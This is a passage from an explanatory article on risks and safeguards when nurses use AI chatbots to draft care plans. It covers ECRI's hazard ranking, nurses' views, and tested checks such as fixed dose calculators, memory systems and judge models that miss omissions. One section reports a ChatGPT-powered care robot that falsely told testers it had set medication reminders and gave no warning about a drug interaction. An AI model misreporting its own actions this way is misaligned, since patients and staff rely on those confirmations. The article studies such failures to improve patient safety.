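The system also avoids the mistake in the invented conversation. The patient's identity details come from the hospital's inpatient system, so no nurse has to retype an age. The model writes each draft from newly retrieved data rather than revising its earlier one. A wrong entry in the record would still reach the draft. The form also has no section for current medicines, so apixaban would appear only if the medical history or another part of the record mentioned it.

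### Typed details and connected records

The Taiwanese software chooses which data the model receives, while other tools let clinicians query the record themselves. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine tool that lets clinicians "chat" with a patient's medical records. One physician credited it with finding critical information buried in a cancer patient's record, which helped the team reach a definitive diagnosis. This is a single favourable case, but a nurse using a chatbot that isn't connected to patient records would not have this kind of help.

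| How details reach the model | Example | Possible source of a wrong or missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse types them | A care-plan conversation in an unconnected chatbot | Her typing, her memory or the chart she copied from |
| Software sends selected data | The Taiwanese handover system | An error in the record, or a field the software doesn't send |
| A clinician questions the record | ChatEHR | An error in the record, or a passage the model misses |

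Results from a connected system therefore don't transfer easily to a nurse who types the details herself. A connection removes one opportunity for error on every shift, but it may also make a wrong record entry look more trustworthy. A nurse who typed the 48 herself may be more willing to question it than if it had come from the hospital's software.

### Nurses' arguments for and against

The nurses Scientific American interviewed mostly discussed alerts and monitoring devices rather than chatbots. They said they were not opposed to technology, and many welcomed tools that developers had carefully validated. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a program to predict which patients would develop bedsores. The hospital's digital chief says adoption is high, partly because the nurse trains her colleagues to use it.

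Nurses' objections often concern software advice that doesn't fit the patient. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when software flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to give intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding volume. The hospital would not comment on the case.

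The catheter was in plain view, but Hart still had to defend his judgement against a colleague who was following the alert. A clinician who notices a problem may also have to convince colleagues.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Staff must evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients already at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. Frequent unnecessary corrections from a care-plan assistant would also take staff away from patients.

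Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, found the alerts from a wearable sensor too vague to act on. After a trial of about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the device. Her complaint is a reason for an assistant to show both the original and the changed value when it flags a change, because a warning such as "patient data may be inconsistent" would be just as vague.

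Members of the New York State Nurses Association told a City Council committee that large private hospital systems were spending money on AI while their units remained understaffed. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified about Sofiya, an AI agent that phones patients before a heart procedure. The director of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but Forbes said nurses still had to check its work. If the time spent checking was not subtracted from the 200 hours, the real saving is smaller.

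The same argument applies to care plans. A hospital that cuts nursing hours because the assistant writes quickly also cuts the time nurses have to open the chart. These accounts come from a few interviews and public testimony, so they can't show how widely nurses share each view.

### What ECRI's ranking rests on

In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI ranks chatbots first among ten hazards for 2026, ahead of a sudden loss of access to electronic records. ECRI notes that clinicians increasingly use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, although nobody has validated them for health care. It also cites an OpenAI analysis in which more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health information, but that figure doesn't show how many were nurses.

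The ranking is an expert judgement about priorities. According to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), ECRI staff nominate topics using incident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research and conversations with people in the field. Reviewers then consider each hazard's severity, frequency and reach, how hard it is to recognize, how much publicity it may attract and whether it is preventable. ECRI states that its topics are not necessarily the most frequently reported problems or those with the worst consequences, so first place doesn't mean that chatbots have injured more patients than the other nine hazards.

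In one of its own tests, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode for electrosurgery (surgery that cuts tissue with an electric current) over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the position, which could burn a patient. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested only general chatbots and excluded those built for health, such as ChatGPT Health. Its tests are therefore more relevant to a nurse using ordinary ChatGPT than to a hospital with a specialized tool.

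In the electrode example, the answer to a sound question was wrong, so a nurse could find the mistake by reading the manufacturer's instructions. Checking the answer against a reference in this way would not reveal a mistyped age.

### A robot that promised medication reminders

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, describe a different kind of false reassurance. They tested a commercial care app that used ChatGPT for conversation and ran on Pepper, a humanoid robot. The app's developer marketed the robots as a way to relieve nursing staff. The app regularly claimed to have set medication reminders, although it could not set them.

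| Test, in spoken German | Completed conversations | Robot confirmed a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a reminder | 154 | 154 |
| Planned series of questions | 28 | 28 |
| Free conversation as a care-home resident | 36 | 28 |

In the 28 free conversations where it confirmed a reminder, the robot also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen with torasemide, a diuretic. The two drugs can interact, but the robot gave no warning.

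The people talking to the robot were testers, so no patient missed a dose. The researchers examined one app with 2024 technology, and a newer model might behave differently. When they tried ChatGPT on its own beforehand, it declined to set reminders in English but implied in German that it could. A hospital that tests an assistant only in English may miss a fault that appears when nurses use another language.

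An assistant could both accept a false fact about the patient, as the invented one does, and make a false claim about its own actions, as the robot did. A chatbot with no access to the chart might state that it had verified the patient's age, and a nurse who believed it would have less reason to check the chart. Even a truthful "I have updated the plan" could sound like confirmation that the new details were right.

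### Why harm would be hard to trace

Suppose the invented patient receives enoxaparin twice a day instead of once and starts to bleed. Bleeding is a known risk of the drug even at the correct dose, so her team may not look for another cause. If they do investigate, the chart will show the order and the injections, but it may not contain the conversation in which the nurse typed the patient's age as 48 instead of 84. If the nurse used a personal account, she may be the only person who can open that conversation, and she may not know she made the mistake.

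A lost precaution is even harder to trace. If the patient falls, the incident report will describe the fall, but someone would have to compare two versions of the plan to find out that the precautions had disappeared when the age changed. Staff may also have no obvious place to report the problem. ECRI asks health workers for reports about medical devices, and a nurse may not think of a general chatbot as one.

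To investigate a wrong age in a care plan, an investigator would need the correct age, the full conversation, the plan that staff followed and a record of the care they gave. With only the correct age and the final plan, she could see that the plan was wrong, but not whether the nurse's first message gave the wrong age or the model accepted a later change without flagging it.

The Taiwanese software stores both the model's draft and the version the nurse confirmed, and Chen, Wu and colleagues plan to compare them. That comparison should reveal many of the errors that nurses corrected, but to find errors left in the confirmed version, someone would also have to check it against the patient or another record.

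Counts of reported harm are therefore probably too low, and a small number of reports would be weak evidence that such errors are rare. Near misses are even less likely to be reported. A nurse who notices the 48, retypes 84 and gets a corrected plan has little reason to file a report, although one would help show how often checking works.

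## Safeguards that have been tested

Hospitals can't rely on incident reports to reveal wrong patient details, so a safeguard has to work before anyone acts on the plan. Adding instructions to the prompt is the simplest option, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it also made models challenge patients who had said nothing wrong. Developers can instead program the software around the model to take values from the chart, calculate doses, track which facts are current or have a second model check the plan.

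Researchers have tested versions of most of these safeguards, but not on a nursing conversation in which a patient detail changed. The effects described for the invented patient are therefore inferred from each safeguard's design.

### Values from the source record

The most direct way to prevent a mistyped age is to take it from the patient's record instead of having the nurse type it, as the Taiwanese hospitals did with their handover system. This would keep the invented patient's age at 84 if the record was right, but the system could still omit her apixaban. The Taiwanese researchers measured time and editing, so their results don't show how many errors the design prevented.

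Connecting a model to outside information helps only if the information is current. In *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing*, Tu, Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that retrieved a 2014 guideline on pressure injuries. The nurse turned the patient every two hours, as the old guideline recommended, and missed early signs of deep tissue injury. They call for regular source updates and human oversight, but the article is a viewpoint and they tested neither.

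Software can also let people type freely and then compare what they typed with the chart. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a wellness-coaching assistant, described in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*. A model first extracts new facts from the patient's messages. A reconciliation step then compares each fact with a read-only copy of the medical record and determines whether the two agree, conflict, or can't be compared because the record lacks the information. This step doesn't assume the record is right. For example, its instructions give less weight to a two-year-old medication list but full weight to an old allergy entry.

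The researchers tested the system on 675 sessions with 26 patients, combining real coaching conversations with invented clinical scenarios. The reconciliation step on its own detected 84.4% of the planted discrepancies and 86.7% of the safety-critical ones. Performance fell when this step relied on facts the model had extracted. The researchers put the loss at 13.6% and traced it to clinical details dropped during extraction. The severity and safety labels came from the process that generated the scenarios, not from clinicians, so the detection rates may not hold on a ward.

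If the copy of the record included her date of birth, this comparison could flag the invented patient's age of 48. It would probably not flag the missing apixaban, because it checks only facts that someone mentions, and the nurse's third message leaves the drug out. To find the omission, the software would have to start from the chart's medication list, as a nurse does in medication reconciliation.

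### Fixed calculators for doses

With a fixed calculator, the model identifies the calculation and finds the age, weight and creatinine in the text, and an ordinary program applies the formula. This addresses errors in arithmetic and in recalling formulas. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, Goodell and colleagues found that calculators built for specific tasks cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents, and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents.

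*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the remaining error comes from the inputs. The researchers wrote fixed programs for 22 clinical calculators, which covered 440 of the 1,100 cases in a public test set. The table gives results on those 440 cases for the larger of their two main models (32 billion parameters).

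| Source of the inputs | How the answer was calculated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model found them in the note | Model recalled the formula and did the arithmetic | 33.5% |
| Researchers supplied them | Model did the arithmetic with the formula in front of it | 91.5% |
| Model found them in the note | Fixed calculator | 97.5% |
| Researchers supplied them | Fixed calculator | 100% |

The first figure is somewhat too low, because in that test the model received at most 120 words of each note. The fixed calculators gave no answer in the other 660 cases, which is safer than a guess but leaves the nurse without help. When models had to recall formulas and find inputs themselves, one of their errors was choosing the wrong body weight for the Cockcroft-Gault formula.

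The 100% means the calculators were right for the patient described in the note. If the nurse enters the wrong age, say 48, even a perfect calculator will give the dose for a 48-year-old, and using a calculator may make that wrong dose more convincing.

*MedMCP-Calc* (2026), which tested models in realistic calculator scenarios, found that they also had difficulty selecting the right calculator when the question was vague. If a nurse asks what dose to expect without mentioning creatinine clearance, the model has to work out that it needs to calculate it. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) argues that researchers should test models mainly on choosing calculators and extracting inputs, since a tool can do the arithmetic.

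Some designs make the inputs easier to check. The calculators in *LabFactory* (2026) return their inputs with the result. They also flag inconsistent units or implausible values so that the model can extract them again. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a similar record of inputs and outputs. The invented patient's wrong age would still pass a plausibility check, so the nurse would have to notice it in the displayed inputs.

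### Memory that separates current facts from old ones

When both ages are in the conversation, the model has to identify which one is current. Zeng and Zhang's voting rule decided whether to use a single earlier assessment. STAM, a memory system, makes that decision for every stored fact. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues designed it for patient records that grow over many visits (*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, September 2026).

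Suppose a new entry says that the prescriber has stopped the invented patient's enoxaparin. STAM would process it in four steps:

1. A model breaks the entry into single statements, such as "enoxaparin stopped".
2. It links each statement to related ones in memory. There are seven types of link, including one between a treatment and its monitoring.
3. The software looks for older statements that the new one may affect. It searches for similar text and also follows links by one step, so it could find "check for new bruises every shift" even though that line doesn't mention enoxaparin.
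4. A model decides which of those older statements still apply. STAM moves outdated ones from a store called ACTIVE to another called HISTORY, records the reason and adds a link to the newer statement if there is one.

For each question, STAM determines whether the answering model receives only current facts or the history as well. On one set of questions about hospital records, GPT-5 scored 85.3 with both and 53.5 with current facts alone.

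The researchers tested the sorting itself on simulated histories of five people with chronic diseases.

| Method | Replaced facts correctly identified | False archiving |
|---|---|---|
| STAM | 53.9% | 7.6% |
| STAM using similar text only | 51.6% | 12.3% |
| Fixed rule that lets new facts replace old ones, except for one-off events | 28.6% | 17.6% |

STAM did much better than the fixed rule but still missed almost half of the replacements. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters did the sorting, and the researchers didn't test a larger one.

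Better sorting did not always produce better answers. On three of four question sets, GPT-5 scored higher when given as much of the original record as fit in its context window than when it used STAM. On the fourth, STAM's lead of 1.6 points could have been due to chance. STAM was slightly ahead on questions about updated facts in one set (68% against 66%). The case for STAM is therefore weaker in a short care-plan chat, where the whole conversation fits in the window.

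STAM would probably handle the two unflagged changes differently. It keeps a fact active unless new information shows that the fact no longer applies, so the apixaban should stay in ACTIVE when the nurse merely leaves it out. That would protect this patient, but it would be wrong if the nurse had left the drug out because the prescriber had stopped it. The age is harder because 48 looks like a newer value, so STAM could move the correct age to HISTORY and link it to the wrong one. STAM was not designed to judge whether a change is true, but a nurse who could see the recorded change could check it.

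In *ECHO*, Külçe, Esen and colleagues (2026) describe a health assistant with a similar memory, which replaces contradicted facts with dated revisions and keeps the old versions. They tested whether the assistant used its tools correctly and recalled facts over a simulated week, but not whether it caught wrong changes.

### Records that preserve every correction

*MedBeads* (Nakajima, 2026), first released in February 2026, puts more emphasis on who approved a change. It proposes storing each observation, order or note as a separate item that nobody can alter without detection. The software computes each item's identifier from its content, so any edit would produce a different identifier. To correct an item, staff add a new one that points to the original and amends or withdraws it.

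STAM relies on a language model to determine what is current, while MedBeads uses fixed rules. Under those rules, a valid withdrawal overrides the original, and an amendment takes effect only with the required clinical sign-off. When MedBeads prepares information for a model, it also lists anything it left out because of its limits on length or how many links to follow.

If a hospital stored the nurse's message in this way, 48 would not replace 84 until a clinician approved the amendment, though the clinician could still do so without opening the chart. The apixaban entry would stay on the patient's record until someone withdrew it. If the patient was harmed, an investigator could see which version the model had received.

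MedBeads is a working prototype, but its clinical benefit is untested. Nakajima converted the records of 1,135 synthetic patients into about 960,000 items and showed that the software could rebuild its indexes from them. These records contained no real chains of corrections, so he checked the correction feature mainly with software tests. He states that the identifier proves only that the content is unchanged, not that it is true, and that no study has yet shown that MedBeads reduces model errors or improves care.

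### Review by a second model

A second model can read the conversation and the finished plan and flag problems. Unlike the traffic-light ratings in Qazi, Ali and colleagues' nudge trial, this review compares one text with another. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested this kind of review on medical consultation notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Each of their 495 test pairs contained an accurate note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

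The researchers tested eight versions of the reviewer, which they call a judge, and measured how reliably each scored the flawed note below the accurate one. Guessing would give 0.5. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Fox and colleagues call this omission blindness. They attribute it to the judge having text to compare with the conversation when a statement is false, but none when a fact is missing.

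In practice, a judge has only one note and no accurate copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best version of the judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the accurate notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times or having software optimize the prompt did not produce a usable check.

Two methods did better by turning the search for omissions into a list of specific questions. The first extracts the important facts from the conversation without seeing the note, grades their severity and then checks whether each one is in the note. It raises an alert only if a critical fact is missing. The second uses one long prompt that tells the model to list and check the facts itself.

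| Method | Notes with any omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Accurate notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed most of the omissions. It returns only a score, so the nurse would have to reread everything, while the separate check identifies the missing fact. The researchers chose both alert rules after seeing some of the results. Neither rule's threshold worked unchanged on real notes from commercial products, so a hospital would need to set its own.

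For the invented patient, a judge with a general instruction to look for problems could easily approve the night-shift plan. A judge that first listed the facts in the conversation would include "takes apixaban at home" and could report that the plan omits it. But if the drug were missing from the medication list and still mentioned on another line, both methods would probably miss the omission. The separate check caught none of the 57 omissions in which the same fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, and the single prompt caught four.

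A judge is less certain to catch the wrong age. The plan and the nurse's latest message both give 48, so the judge could mark the age as supported by the conversation. To catch the error, it would have to detect that an earlier message gives 84.

Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual errors. The task was different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest a person could catch some omissions that a second model would miss.

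### A list of changes for the nurse to confirm

The software could also list the changes for the nurse and hold back the affected part of the plan until she confirms them. For the invented patient, the list would read "Age: 84 → 48" and "Apixaban: listed → not listed". The software could compare the two plans as well and add "Falls precautions: removed". The nurse would then check each line against the chart.

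Pugh and colleagues suggest that software could respond to a discrepancy with an alert or a clarifying question, but they evaluated only the detection of discrepancies, not the responses. A nurse might also approve the list from memory without opening the chart.

Checking also depends on how nurses enter the details. If they fill in fixed fields for age, weight, allergies and anticoagulants, an ordinary program can find every difference. If they write in prose, a model has to extract the details first and may lose some, as it did in the coaching sessions.

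If the mistakes are already in the nurse's first message, a change list can't reveal them, and neither can STAM or a second model given only the conversation. A check against the hospital record could, if the record is right and the software looks for missing medicines as well as conflicting facts.

### The cost of false alarms

Each of these checks will sometimes flag a correct detail. Suppose nurses and an assistant complete 1,000 turns, and 2% of them contain a wrong change. A check detects 80% of the wrong changes but also flags 10% of the other turns.

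The check finds 16 of the 20 wrong changes. It also raises false alarms on 98 of the other 980 turns (10%), so only 16 of its 114 alerts, or about 14%, are correct. A nurse would have to deal with roughly six false alarms for each real error the check finds. The next table changes one assumption at a time, and its numbers are also illustrative.

| Assumption | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
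|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| The check detects every wrong change | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% | 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| 10% of turns contain a wrong change | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Catching every error barely helps, because most alerts are false alarms from the much larger number of turns without errors. Reducing false alarms helps far more.

Checking only details that could alter a dose or a safety warning could reduce false alerts. Suppose half of the 20 wrong changes could do so, and the check still detects 80% of those but now raises an alert on 1% of the correct turns. It would produce eight true alerts and about ten false ones, so about 45% of the alerts would be true. The nurse would see about 18 alerts instead of 114, but the check would ignore the ten less serious mistakes.

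Fox and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they extended their separate check from critical facts to supporting ones. The check then flagged 59.0% of the notes with an omission, up from 24.6%, but it also flagged 35.7% of the accurate notes, up from 2.7%, because a good note often leaves out less important facts.

A hospital would need to define which details count as critical. Without written criteria, two models in the same study agreed on severity only slightly more often than chance. Two models that used a written guide agreed much more closely.

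For doses, a fixed calculator could apply the definition by calculating the result with both the old and new values. If the invented patient's weight changed from 50 to 51 kg, her estimated clearance would rise from 27.5 to 28.1 mL/min and she would stay on the lower dosing schedule, so the software could simply note the change. If her age changed from 84 to 48, her clearance would cross the 30 mL/min cut-off, and the software should ask about the change. A weight change from 50 to 55 kg would also cross the cut-off, even though a reader might consider five kilograms unimportant.

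Allergies and anticoagulants need a different rule, because no formula shows how much a missing entry matters. The software could prompt for confirmation whenever one of these entries disappears or a revision removes a safety precaution, since losing the falls precautions would not affect any dose calculation. Researchers have yet to test this combination of rules, so its false-alarm rate on a ward is unknown.
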